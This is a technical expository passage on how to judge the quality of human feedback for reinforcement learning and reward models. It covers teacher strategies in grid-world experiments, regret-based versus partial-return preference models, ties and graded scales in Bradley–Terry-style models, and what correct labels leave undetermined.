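In 2016, Sahni and colleagues tested several teaching strategies with simulated teachers, which let them control which optimal actions each teacher approved. The strategies are easiest to compare in the four-action state from earlier, where Left and Up are equally good and the other two actions are worse.

- The all-policy teacher approves Left and Up and rejects the rest, as Teacher A did in the previous section.
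- The single-policy teacher has one optimal action for every state. Like Teacher B, it approves Left and rejects everything else, including Up.
- The single-path teacher has one route from the start to the goal. It approves the next move along that route, rejects other moves made from it, and is silent everywhere else.
- The adaptive teacher starts out like the all-policy teacher, then increasingly favours the optimal action that the learner has taken most often.

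The adaptive teacher approves an optimal action a with probability exp(n(a) − n_max), where n(a) is the number of times the learner has taken it and n_max is the highest count among the optimal actions. If the learner has gone Left five times and Up three times, this teacher always approves Left but approves Up with probability e⁻², or about 0.14. Human teachers may behave somewhat like this. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that people's approval of an action depends partly on the learner's current policy.

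Each teacher gave feedback about 30% of the time, apart from the single-path teacher's silences, and none made random errors. The learner combined Q-learning with a version of Advise that has separate error rates for optimal and non-optimal actions. With the researchers' settings, an approval multiplies the odds that an action is optimal by 3.5 and a rejection halves them.

The tasks were small grids with walls. The learner earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for falling into a pit, and either event ended the episode. In the grid that the researchers call the pits domain, two equally short routes lead to the goal, and one of them runs beside a row of pits. Both routes are optimal for a learner that makes no mistakes, but a learner that is still trying random moves will sometimes fall in when it takes the route beside the pits. The researchers built single-policy and single-path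 teachers for each route.

Averaged over 1,000 runs, learners with a safe-route teacher reached the optimal reward first. More surprisingly, learners with the risky single-policy teacher reached it sooner than those with the all-policy teacher. In t-tests on each episode's average reward, the reward differed significantly from the optimum until episode 109 with the risky single-policy teacher and until episode 177 with the all-policy teacher. After those episodes the tests no longer detected a shortfall, though one may have remained.

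These two teachers disagree only in the start state, because no other state in this grid has two optimal actions. There, the risky teacher rejects the first step of the safe route. Under the set-based score at τ = 0, that rejection is an error and the all-policy teacher is perfect, yet its learners took longer. Sahni and colleagues attribute this to the risky teacher restricting exploration, which lets its learner master one dangerous route sooner than the other learner masters the whole grid.

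The researchers then changed the grid and the starting position. The "blocks" grids have no pits, and their two main routes are equally good in every respect. Each large grid has 57 states with two optimal actions each, which gives 2⁵⁷ optimal policies.

| Grid | Starting position | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small, with pits | Fixed | Safe-route teachers fastest, all-policy teacher slower than the risky ones |
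| Small blocks | Fixed | Almost no difference |
| Large, with pits | Fixed | Safe single-policy teacher ahead of safe single-path, which beat all-policy and adaptive |
| Large blocks | Fixed | All-policy teacher slightly ahead, single-path slowest |
| Large, with pits | Random | All-policy and adaptive teachers best |

The single-path teacher did worse in the large grids because it gives feedback only along one route, and an untrained learner rarely stays on that route. In the large blocks grid, where mistakes only waste time, the all-policy teacher had a small advantage.

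Random starting positions reversed the ranking in the large grid with pits. With a fixed start, the learner only has to perfect one route. When each episode begins in a random empty square, it has to know what to do everywhere, including beside the pits. The safe teacher had steered its learner away from the pits, so the learner was poorly prepared when it started near them. The all-policy teacher had encouraged its learner to explore the whole grid. Even the risky teacher overtook the safe one after about 15 episodes, because its learner, after falling into pits often at first, learned to avoid them.

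The teachers followed the same rules in both conditions, so a learner's score depends on the situations the learner will face as well as on label quality. In the Pac-Man experiment, the ghost turned at random at junctions, which put the learner in many different situations. That makes the experiment more like the random-start condition, in which the all-policy teacher did well, and gives some indirect support to the conjecture about the volunteers.

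Results from a robot-cleaning simulation also favour teachers with wide experience. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, trained 100 programs to wipe a table, which can be done in a short or a long way. They chose two as advisers, a specialist that usually took the short way and a "polymath" that had practised both about equally. The specialist earned a total reward of 333 during its own training and the polymath earned −13. However, learners advised by the specialist did only slightly better than learners with no advice, while the polymath's learners improved faster and reached higher rewards. The specialist had little useful advice for states off its usual route, but it still gave advice there, unlike the single-path teacher, which stayed silent. Because the long way earns less, the experiment shows the value of knowing how to act off the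 best route, which is different from approving several equally good routes.

### When a rejected action really is worse

In a separate study in *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues asked 10 graduate students to judge a program's moves in the small pits and blocks grids, then interviewed them. In the pits grid, six said they preferred the safer of the two optimal routes, most often because it was less dangerous. The other four had no preference, and one participant wanted the program "to know more than one path". Nobody preferred either route in the blocks grid. Because these answers come from interviews, they are weaker evidence of how the students labelled the moves.

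Suppose one of the six students rejects the first step of the risky route. At τ = 0 this counts as a mistake, because the step has zero regret. But regret is calculated as if the learner acts perfectly afterwards, which a learner in training doesn't do. Say the risky route has eight steps beside pits, the learner moves at random on 10% of them, and one random move in four ends in a pit. The learner then survives all eight steps with probability 0.975⁸, or about 0.82. Ignoring delays, its average reward is about 6.3, compared with 10 on the safe route, so the student's rejection is good advice for this learner.

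Rejecting an acceptable action therefore misleads the learner if some later situation requires that action, or if it is easier to learn than the alternative. But the rejection can speed up learning if the learner can always use another equally good strategy, because there is then less to learn. A teacher could aim for the same gain by recommending one strategy first without calling the others wrong.

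These experiments are small and old, and all used tabular learners, which store a separate value for each action in each state. In a table, rejecting Up in one state has no direct effect on its value in any other. A neural network generalises between similar states, so the same rejection could also discourage Up in a nearby state where it is the only good move. Generalisation could also let a few approvals teach a strategy more quickly. Sahni and colleagues say it is unclear how their conclusions extend to continuous and high-dimensional tasks.

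### Later evidence from neural networks

Moreira, Rivas and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment*, trained a neural network to sort six objects with a simulated robot arm. A person or a previously trained program chose the arm's actions for 100 steps before the main training. Total reward over 300 episodes was 370 without advice, 590 with a person's advice and 607 with the program's, and the difference between the two advisers was not significant (p = 0.40). A little advice clearly helped, but the task leaves little room for different strategies because each object takes a grab, a move to the one correct table and a drop.

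A closer comparison comes from parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. Many parsers build a tree step by step, and different sequences of actions can produce the same tree. During training, a procedure called an oracle calculates the correct actions from a known tree. The parser learns by imitating correct answers, with no human approvals and no pits, so parsing can test the effect of accepting several answers but not the effect of danger during exploration.

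Goldberg and Nivre (2013), in *Training Deterministic Parsers with Non-Deterministic Oracles*, pointed out that parsers normally learned from static oracles, which assume a single standard sequence of actions. A dynamic oracle instead gives all the optimal actions in any state, including states the parser reached by mistake. An action is optimal if it doesn't worsen the best tree the parser can still build. The optimal actions are the acceptable set at τ = 0 when the value is the accuracy of the final tree.

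*Training with Exploration Improves a Greedy Stack LSTM Parser* (Ballesteros, Goldberg and colleagues, 2016) compared the two types of oracle in a neural parser. The dynamic oracle raised the percentage of words attached to the correct parent from 92.08% to 92.66% in English and from 85.66% to 86.07% in Chinese. However, the parser with the dynamic oracle was also trained to recover from its own errors, which may account for the gain. In *Span-Based Constituency Parsing with a Structure-Label System and Provably Optimal Dynamic Oracles* (2016), both oracles gave an accuracy (F1) of 91.38 on the development data. Accuracy improved when the parser chose some of its training actions at random, which suggests that training on errors matters more than the type of oracle.

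*Sequential Graph Dependency Parser* (2019) provides better evidence for accepting several answers. A network trained to build its output in one fixed order attached 81.03% of words correctly, while every version trained to accept any valid next action reached at least 90.89%. One of these versions scored 91.02% even though it followed only the oracle's correct actions during training, so practice at recovering from errors cannot explain its advantage. But it was also trained on a greater variety of correct sequences, and a different fixed order might have worked better than the one tested.

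A training method can accept every good action without requiring the learner to use them all. Ballesteros and colleagues trained their parser to maximise the total probability of the correct actions. In the four-action state, a learner that gives Left a probability of 0.9 and Up zero would score the same as one that gives each 0.45. *Screen Parsing* (2021), which trains a network to reconstruct an app's layout from a screenshot, also lets the network choose among the optimal actions. The training program carries out the network's highest-rated action if it is optimal, and otherwise picks an optimal action at random.

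*Non-Monotonic Sequential Text Generation* (2019), which trains a network to write the words of a sentence in any order, goes further and encourages the network to narrow its choices. Its uniform oracle gives every valid action the same target probability. The paper argues that this oracle is hard to imitate because it favours no particular order. Its "coaching" oracle multiplies the uniform targets by the network's current probabilities and rescales them. If Left and Up are the valid actions and the network gives them 0.6 and 0.2, the uniform targets are 0.5 each and the coaching targets are 0.75 and 0.25. This has a similar effect to the adaptive teacher. Coaching can narrow the options too early, so the paper proposes a mixture of the two oracles. When *Sequential Graph Dependency Parser* compared them, every version with coaching scored at least 91.04% and every version with the uniform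 oracle at most 91.02%. That difference is tiny compared with the ten points gained by accepting any valid action.

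## How much a mistaken label matters

The proportion correct counts every mistaken label equally, although one mistake can cost the learner far more than another.

In the four-action state, Left and Up are worth 10, Right is worth 9.5 and Down is worth 0. Teacher B approves only Left and scores 75% against the optimal set, because Up is also optimal. A new Teacher D approves Left, Up and Down and also scores 75%, because Down is not optimal. A learner that follows Teacher B goes Left and loses nothing, while one that follows Teacher D may go Down and lose 10.

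### Weighting mistakes by regret

A regret-weighted error measures mistakes by what they cost the learner. One version starts from the set of actions that the teacher approves in a state. Let e(a) be the regret of action a if it exceeds the tolerance τ, and zero otherwise, so that differences within the tolerance do not count. Then

cost of wrongful rejections = the smallest e(a) among the approved actions,

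cost of wrongful approvals = the average e(a) among the approved actions − the smallest.

The cost of rejections is above zero only if the teacher has rejected every acceptable action, since even a learner that picks the best approved action must then lose something. The cost of approvals is the extra loss from approved actions that are worse than the best approved one. Together they equal the average loss, beyond the tolerance, of a learner that picks evenly among the approved actions and acts perfectly afterwards. With τ = 0, the costs are:

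| Teacher | Approves | Proportion correct | Cost of wrongful rejections | Cost of wrongful approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Left, Up | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| B | Left | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| C | Everything | 50% | 0 | 2.63 |
| D | Left, Up, Down | 75% | 0 | 3.33 |
| E | Right | 25% | 0.5 | 0 |

Teacher E is wrong about three of the four actions, but the learner loses only 0.5 as a result, compared with 3.33 from Teacher D's one mistake.

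Teachers C and D both approve Down, and C also wrongly approves Right. Oddly, C still has the lower average e(a), because a learner with more actions to choose from goes Down less often. Using the largest e(a) instead of the average removes this effect and gives both teachers a value of 10. Which version is better depends on how the learner chooses among approved actions. Both versions need a rule for states in which the teacher rejects every action, and neither counts the risk of later slips, such as a fall into the pits in Sahni and colleagues' grid.

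This score is hard to use mainly because it requires the true value of every action, which people seldom know. Knowing the reward function is not enough. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that generating labels from regret requires optimal advantages, which are the regrets with the sign reversed, and computing them means solving the task first. The score is therefore mostly useful in simulators and small test problems. It also depends on τ, and at τ = 1 Teacher E scores no worse than Teacher A.

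### What people judge when they compare

For comparison labels, the reference answer also depends on a theory of what people are judging. Most methods assume that people judge a clip by its partial return, which is the sum of the rewards during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge it by its regret, which is the sum of the regrets of its actions. Both models use the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula:

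partial-return model: P(1 preferred to 2) = logistic(partial return of 1 − partial return of 2),

regret model: P(1 preferred to 2) = logistic(regret of 2 − regret of 1).

If outcomes are deterministic and there is no discounting, the regret of a clip equals the best achievable value at its start, minus its partial return, minus the best achievable value at its end. The regret model therefore accounts for the state in which the clip ends, which the partial-return model leaves out. Knox and colleagues give the example of two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape carries a penalty, so the clip of the car about to crash scores higher under the partial-return model.

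The models also disagree in a small driving task with rewards like those in Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. A van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the task. It starts four moves from the goal, so the best achievable value is 50 − 4 = 46. In one clip, the van drives two moves towards the goal, and in the other it drives two moves away from it and lands on a coin.

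| Clip | Rewards | Partial return | Best value at the end | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Towards the goal | −1, −1 | −2 | 48 | 0 |
| Away, to a coin | −1, 0 | −1 | 44 | 3 |

The partial-return model gives the coin clip a 73% chance of being preferred, while the regret model gives the clip in which the van drives towards the goal a 95% chance. If a person prefers the second clip, their label is correct under the regret model but mistaken under the partial-return model.

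Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by teaching participants a similar delivery game, with the rewards expressed as sums of money, and asking them to compare pairs of clips. The researchers excluded participants who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On choices held out from the fitting, the average cross-entropy (lower is better) was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.69 for a coin toss. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people's choices still correlated with how much each clip had improved the van's position.

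The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Losses of 0.57 and 0.62 mean that the recorded choice typically had a predicted probability of about 0.57 and 0.54, respectively. A label that contradicts either model is therefore only weak evidence that the person made a mistake. The game was also designed to be hard to play optimally, so people could only have estimated regret roughly.

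The two models agree when both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and each action has only one possible outcome. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that the difference largely disappears in most language-model training, where each label concerns a single step. The difference matters most for short clips of longer tasks, which are common in robotics.

The models also disagree when luck affects the outcome. Buying a lottery ticket that wins is a poor decision with a good outcome. The regret model penalises the decision. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also consider a change-in-expected-return model, which gives credit for the win because it adds the reward received to the change in the best achievable value.

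They then tested whether they could change what people base their choices on without changing the reward function. Showing people the calculated partial return or regret of each clip brought their choices close to the corresponding model, as did training them to follow one of the models. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, significant only for some models and settings. When people had to apply their training to a new task, their choices no longer conformed to one of the models, perhaps because of fatigue. A low proportion correct can therefore come from the instructions or the interface as well as from careless annotators.

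### Human labels that contradict the reward

In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared human labels with a benchmark's ground-truth reward on two sets of clips of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. The clips in the pen-human set come from human demonstrations. Those in pen-cloned come from a mixture of demonstrations and imitations of them, according to *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of the pen-human comparisons and 55% of the pen-cloned comparisons, while random labels would have contradicted it in about 50%.

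Yang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to noisy annotation. To study its effect, they corrupted a growing share of the labels in simulated tasks with a four-legged robot. As the share approached 50%, every preference-based method they tested got worse and their own method's lead shrank. They conclude that the quality of the human labels is the main limit on their method's performance with the robot hand.

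This control shows that artificial noise harms learning in the four-legged tasks, but not that the labels for the hand contained the same sort of noise. Policies that Yang and colleagues trained on the hand labels with their method scored 70.2 on pen-human and 89.0 on pen-cloned, which would be surprising if most of the labels were wrong. But these scores are weak evidence that the labels were good, because training for the pen task also rewarded the policy for imitating the recorded actions. The pen data also belong to D4RL, a benchmark collection on which learners can sometimes do well even with wrong rewards, so Yang and colleagues ran their main experiments elsewhere.

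Random mistakes by annotators cannot explain a long-run contradiction rate above 50%, since even someone who ignored the clips would match the reward half the time. The observed excess could still be due to chance. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports 100 pairs in each preference set for the pen task. If every label were a coin toss, about 3% of such sets would have 60 or more contradictions, and about 18% would have 55 or more. However, the annotators were domain experts with specific criteria to apply, so they probably did not choose at random.

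Many of the pairs may instead have been near-ties. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) describes the reward in this family of hand tasks as sparse, so two clips of 100 time steps could easily earn similar totals. Careful people would then contradict the reward about half the time, but each contradiction would matter little. Sixty contradictions, each over a difference of 0.1, would add up to 6, less than the loss from going Down once. For most of their simulated labels, Yang and colleagues used a program that recorded a tie if two returns were similar.

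The annotators may also have been judging something other than the reward. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* describes a labelling protocol in which the researchers define a set of desirable behaviours and tell people to label accordingly. If the instructions favour a steady grip, for instance, and the reward depends on the angle of the pen, a label can follow the instructions and still contradict the reward. Labels could also contradict the reward if annotators judged by regret instead of partial return. Unlike random mistakes and near-ties, a difference in criteria could keep the contradiction rate above 50% in a much larger sample.

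The two percentages alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart, but more detailed data could be. If near-ties are responsible, contradictions should be rare among pairs with large differences in reward. If the annotators used different criteria, contradictions should remain common among those pairs, and each annotator should give the same answer when shown a pair again. Careless annotators would often change their answers. Given the annotators' expertise and instructions, near-ties and different criteria both seem more likely than carelessness.

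### What correct labels leave undetermined

Correct labels can still omit information the learner needs. Teacher A approves Left and Up and rejects Right and Down, which is correct at τ = 0. She would give the same labels if Right were worth 0 and Down 9.5. If Left and Up were later blocked, the learner would have to guess between Right and Down, even with more labels from Teacher A, and a wrong guess would lose 9.5.

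This is an example of partial identifiability, which means that even unlimited data would fit several different reward functions. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied how precisely different kinds of data determine the reward. They prove that knowing all the optimal actions in every state narrows the reward only to the set of functions that make exactly those actions optimal. One can construct such a function with any chosen value for each state and any positive regret for each non-optimal action.

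When several reward functions fit the feedback, the ambiguity does no harm if the learner only needs an optimal policy for the same environment, because all of them have the same optimal policies. It matters if the learner sometimes chooses a suboptimal action, since the feedback doesn't determine whether the loss is small or disastrous. It also matters if the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues show that when rewards can depend on the next state, many kinds of data leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever actions have different effects in the new environment.

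Labels from only a few states restrict the reward even less. Skalse and colleagues show that data from optimal behaviour hardly restrict the reward in states that the behaviour never visits. A teacher who labels ten easy states out of a hundred can score 100% while giving the learner no guidance in the other ninety. The ten labels may also add little information. If the learner is already 99% sure of an answer, a reliable label removes about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit when two answers are equally likely.

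Perfect comparisons have a similar limitation. Someone who always picks the better action will choose Left over Right 100 times out of 100, and Left over Down just as often. These labels reveal the order of the actions but not how much better one is than another. A person who follows the Bradley–Terry model chooses Left over Right only about 62 times out of 100, and inverting the formula recovers a difference of about 0.5. The 38 "mistakes" make it possible to estimate the size of the difference, although a score based on proportion correct penalises them. Skalse and colleagues stress that this works only if people's errors follow the assumed formula exactly and the data are unlimited. With 100 comparisons, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.1 to 0.9.

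Preference labels don't record how much better one outcome is than another, and sometimes that determines which action is best. Knox and colleagues give an example with a safe action worth 0 and a risky action that has an even chance of winning r points or losing 10. People who compare the outcomes without error prefer winning to the safe result and the safe result to losing, whatever positive number r is. But the risky action is worth 0.5 on average if r is 11 and −0.5 if r is 9, so the best action is risky in the first case and safe in the second, even though the labels are the same.

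Another gap arises under the partial-return model because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the labels on comparisons of equal-length clips, but it can change the best policy. Suppose a task gives a reward of −1 per step until the learner reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, so the best policy is now to avoid the goal for ever. The regret model avoids both problems. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels on every pair of clips, regret-based preferences identify all the optimal policies, even if people never err. That guarantee requires people to judge by regret and to recognise optimal behaviour.

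### Graded scores

Asking teachers for a score instead of "right" or "wrong" shows more directly how serious each mistake is. A teacher who gives Left and Up 10, Right 9 and Down 0 has shown that Down is a much worse mistake than Right. The usual objection is that people use such scales inconsistently.

*From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 90 online workers, who watched three-second clips of a robot trying to press a button. Half rated each action good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. Everyone saw the same 100 clips twice in a row without being told, so the researchers could measure how often people agreed with themselves.

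| Type of feedback | Agreement between a person's two ratings | Agreement from even random choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0–10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0–10, within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0–10, within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

Exact scores were much less consistent than binary labels, but the difference disappeared when Yu and colleagues allowed a gap of two points. The last column is only a rough guide, because people do not use every score equally often, but it suggests that the graded scores were not just noise. The whole study took an average of 29 minutes 56 seconds with scores, only 34 seconds longer than with binary labels.

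Yu and colleagues found no significant difference between scores and binary labels in how well they correlated with the robot's normalised action values, action rankings and advantages. After correction for multiple tests, a typical person's pattern of scores differed significantly from those of 84% of the others in the group, compared with 58% for binary labels. Between the two viewings, 27 of the 45 people who gave scores changed their pattern significantly, as did 15 of the 45 who gave binary labels. The same score may therefore mean different things when two people give it, or when one person gives it twice, ten minutes apart.

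Yu and colleagues next trained a separate TAMER learner on each person's feedback. Learners trained on raw scores, with 5 subtracted so that low scores became negative, earned about 0.9 points less on average than those trained on binary labels. The researchers then rescaled the scores with an algorithm called STEADY. It puts each new score from a person into a positive or a negative group, whichever keeps the two groups furthest apart, and gives more weight to scores far from the opposite group. Learners trained on the rescaled scores earned 4.22 points more than those trained on binary labels, on a scale that ran from −50 to 14.

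This suggests that graded scores contain useful extra information once an algorithm adjusts for how each person uses the scale. Two simpler ways of splitting the scores into good and bad gave results about 5 and 6 points below STEADY's. But no comparison kept STEADY's two groups while dropping its weights, so the gain may have come from better sorting rather than from the sizes of the scores. The test also used only one task, which was easy.

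Scores that vary by two points could still reveal the worst mistakes. In the four-action state, they would easily distinguish Down from the other actions but could not reliably distinguish Right from Left.

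## Comparing two acceptable options

Comparison labels are hard to score when both options are acceptable, because the annotator has to pick one even if neither is better.

### Ties, near-ties and incomparable options

Two options form an exact tie if they have the same value, like Left and Up in the four-action state. They form a near-tie if their values differ by no more than the tolerance τ. Left is worth 10 and Right 9.5, so they are a near-tie at τ = 1.

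Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good, usually because they are good in different ways. For example, one reply to a medical question might be precise but blunt, and another kind but vague. A small improvement to one option breaks a tie, but it may not make incomparable options comparable. If someone corrects a typing error in the blunt reply, a person who could not choose between the replies probably still can't. A single reward per reply cannot represent this, because if the two original replies have equal rewards, the corrected one must score higher than both.

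An annotator who calls a pair "equal" could mean any of these things, or could be unsure. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) attributes ties either to options of the same quality or to a judge who cannot detect the difference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models using a graded scale whose middle level covers both approximate equality and uncertainty.

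Accuracy has no meaning when two options are exactly tied. Neither answer is wrong, so any reference label that marks one as better is arbitrary. If that label is chosen at random, a careful annotator and one who tosses a coin will both match it half the time.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Near-ties have a correct answer at τ = 0, but good annotators will often get it wrong. Suppose an annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the four action values as rewards.

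| Pair | Difference in value | Chance of choosing the better action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left and Up | 0 | no better action |
| Left and Right | 0.5 | 62% |
| Up and Right | 0.5 | 62% |
| Left and Down | 10 | over 99.9% |
| Up and Down | 10 | over 99.9% |
| Right and Down | 9.5 | over 99.9% |

This annotator's expected accuracy is 85% over the five untied pairs. If the reference also names an arbitrary winner for Left and Up, accuracy falls to 79%. The errors on the untied pairs reveal the sizes of the differences between actions, so the missing 15% does not indicate bad feedback.

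The score also depends on which pairs the annotator sees. It is 62% if every pair compares Right with Left or Up, and almost 100% if every pair includes Down. Suppose a trained learner goes Left 45% of the time, Up 45%, and Right and Down 5% each. If the experimenter draws two of its actions at random and shows them whenever they differ, 69% of the pairs compare Left with Up. If the reference for those pairs is arbitrary, the same annotator scores about 60%. The annotator's score therefore falls as the learner improves, because more of the pairs contain two good options.

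At τ = 1, an experimenter might leave out the near-ties as well as the exact tie. That leaves only the three pairs that include Down, and the annotator's score rises to almost 100%. Comparison accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the sizes of the differences and the share of pairs left out.

### What forced choice does to a reward model

Now suppose that ten people compare Left and Up, and the interface makes each of them pick one. Seven pick Left and three pick Up. A Bradley–Terry reward model fits these labels best when its predicted probability of choosing Left is 0.7:

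1 / (1 + exp(−gap)) = 0.7, so gap = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85.

The true gap between Left and Right is zero, so the fitted gap overstates the difference. This result is unremarkable, since ten fair coin tosses split 7–3 or more unevenly about 34% of the time. With a 10–0 split, no finite gap fits best, because a larger one always fits slightly better. The same is true of any pair with a single label, so keeping the gap small then depends on similar pairs or on limits to the reward model's training.

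If people break ties at random, more labels will usually bring the fitted gap closer to zero. On an exact tie, the gap will usually be within 0.4 of zero with 100 labels and within about 0.12 with 1,000. More labels do not correct a habit that annotators share. If they choose the longer of two equally good replies 70% of the time, the gap stays near 0.85 however many labels there are, and the reward model learns to favour length. A policy trained on its scores would then replace acceptable short replies with longer ones that are no better.

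### Letting annotators declare a tie

Adding a "tie" button would help distinguish indifference from disagreement when annotators split evenly between two replies. Indifferent annotators could choose it, while those with a preference would still pick a side. Annotators could also list every answer they find reasonable, which gives a response set.

The Bradley–Terry model gives ties zero probability, so researchers who collect ties need a different model. Two extensions are standard, and in both, Δ is the reward of option a minus the reward of option b.

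In the Rao–Kupper model (1967), a person perceives the difference with some noise and declares a winner only if it seems larger than a threshold, ln θ:

P(a wins) = 1 / (1 + θ exp(−Δ)),

P(b wins) = 1 / (1 + θ exp(Δ)),

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) × P(a wins) × P(b wins).

The Davidson model (1970) treats the tie as a third option whose weight is ν times the geometric mean of the other two weights. If D = exp(Δ/2) + exp(−Δ/2) + ν, then

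P(a wins) = exp(Δ/2) / D,

P(b wins) = exp(−Δ/2) / D,

P(tie) = ν / D.

With θ = 1 or ν = 0, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out, the models reduce to Bradley–Terry. The parameter sets how common ties are, and *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) notes that different applications need different values. In both models, ties become more likely as the rewards get closer. With θ = 3 and ν = 2, people report an exact tie as a tie half the time:

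| Pair | Model | Better action wins | Tie | Worse action wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left and Right | Rao–Kupper | 35.5% | 47.7% | 16.8% |
| Left and Right | Davidson | 31.6% | 49.2% | 19.2% |
| Left and Down | Rao–Kupper | 99.99% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Left and Down | Davidson | 98.7% | 1.3% | under 0.01% |

Under the Davidson model, 62% of those who name a winner between Left and Right choose Left, the same as under Bradley–Terry. This satisfies Luce's choice axiom, which requires the ratio between the probabilities of two choices to stay the same when other answers become available. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes the Davidson model as "gated", meaning that one step determines whether there is a winner and a separate Bradley–Terry choice determines which option it is. In the Rao–Kupper model,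 the same noisy impression determines both. People with a weak impression call a tie, so those who name a winner are more reliable, and 68% of them choose Left. The Rao–Kupper model seems more natural when ties come from differences that people can't see.

A tie button lowers the expected accuracy of an annotator who follows the Davidson model. With ν = 2 and a reference that accepts "tie" only for Left and Up, expected accuracy over all six pairs is 68%, compared with 79% under forced choice. At τ = 1, where "tie" is also the right answer for the two near-ties, expected accuracy is 74%. Scores from interfaces with and without a tie button are therefore not comparable.

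Many researchers keep the Bradley–Terry model and convert the ties into ordinary labels. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes earlier work that counted each tie as half a win and half a loss. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists two other common rules, which are to give both options a full win or to ignore the tie. The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose that ten people compare two options, and three prefer a, one prefers b and six call it a tie:

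| Treatment of the six ties | Fitted reward gap |
| --- | --- |
| Ignore them | 1.10 |
| Davidson model, ν = 2 | 0.81 |
| Rao–Kupper model, θ = 3 | 0.50 |
| Half a win for each option | 0.41 |
| A full win for each option | 0.25 |

If the options are exactly tied, ignoring the ties gives the worst estimate, because it relies only on the four people who happened to choose one option. But a smaller gap is not always more accurate, since counting ties as wins would also shrink a real difference. The advantage of the tie models is that researchers can estimate θ or ν from the whole set of labels, then use it to judge how much six ties in ten should count.

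Evidence that tie models produce better reward models is limited. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from adding ties to a Bradley–Terry model, but its experiments had no real human-labelled data with ties, which are expensive to collect. The experiments therefore show that a tie model can help when the data contain ties of the expected kind, but not whether people use a tie button in the way the model assumes. For instance, a hurried annotator might press it to avoid thinking, and two annotators might have different thresholds for calling a tie.

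*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* ranks machine-learning programs by their results on many datasets, and declares a tie when the difference is too small to matter in practice. The Davidson model fitted these data clearly worse than all three simple rules, a result the paper calls unexpected for a model designed to handle ties. The comparison may not have been fair, because the Davidson model had to predict ties as a separate outcome, whereas the simple rules removed or converted them beforehand. The ties also came from a numerical rule applied to test results, so this is weak evidence about human judgement.

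### Graded preferences

Instead of a single tie button, some interfaces offer a scale from "much worse" through "equal" to "much better". Afsharrad and colleagues model these answers with an ordered logit, a standard statistical model for ordered categories. It divides the possible reward differences into intervals, one for each answer, and training learns the thresholds between them along with the rewards. If ζ(k) is the threshold at the top of level k, then

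P(answer is level k or lower) = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ − ζ(k))).

On a seven-level scale with thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, an annotator comparing Left with Right answers "equal" 23% of the time, "Left slightly better" 23%, "Left better" 19% and "Left much better" 8%, and prefers Right to some degree 27% of the time. When comparing Left with Down, the annotator answers "Left much better" 99.9% of the time. If the scale has only the levels "worse", "equal" and "better", and the two thresholds are equally far from zero on either side, the model is the Rao–Kupper model.

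Afsharrad and colleagues compare their model with three earlier methods that adjust the Bradley–Terry loss by hand. A margin method subtracts a fixed amount from the reward gap, such as 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better", so that stronger preferences need larger gaps. A scaling method multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference. A soft-label method sets a target probability for each level of preference strength, for example 0.95 for the strongest and 0.65 for the weakest.

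These methods differ in how far they push apart the rewards of two nearly equal options. Under the margin and scaling methods, a larger gap always reduces the loss, so even a "negligibly better" label keeps widening it. With a soft label of 0.65, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. The ordered logit also has a gap that minimizes the loss for every level except the two extremes, and it learns that gap from the data.

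Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three language models on two sets of seven-level human comparisons, then tested them on two benchmarks, giving 12 cases. Their main version, which uses symmetric thresholds, had the highest overall score in seven cases, one of the three older methods did in four, and another ordinal method did in the remaining case. In its seven wins, the main version led the best older method by 0.2 to 4.1 percentage points. This advantage is modest, and each model comes from a single random seed, so chance could account for many of the differences.

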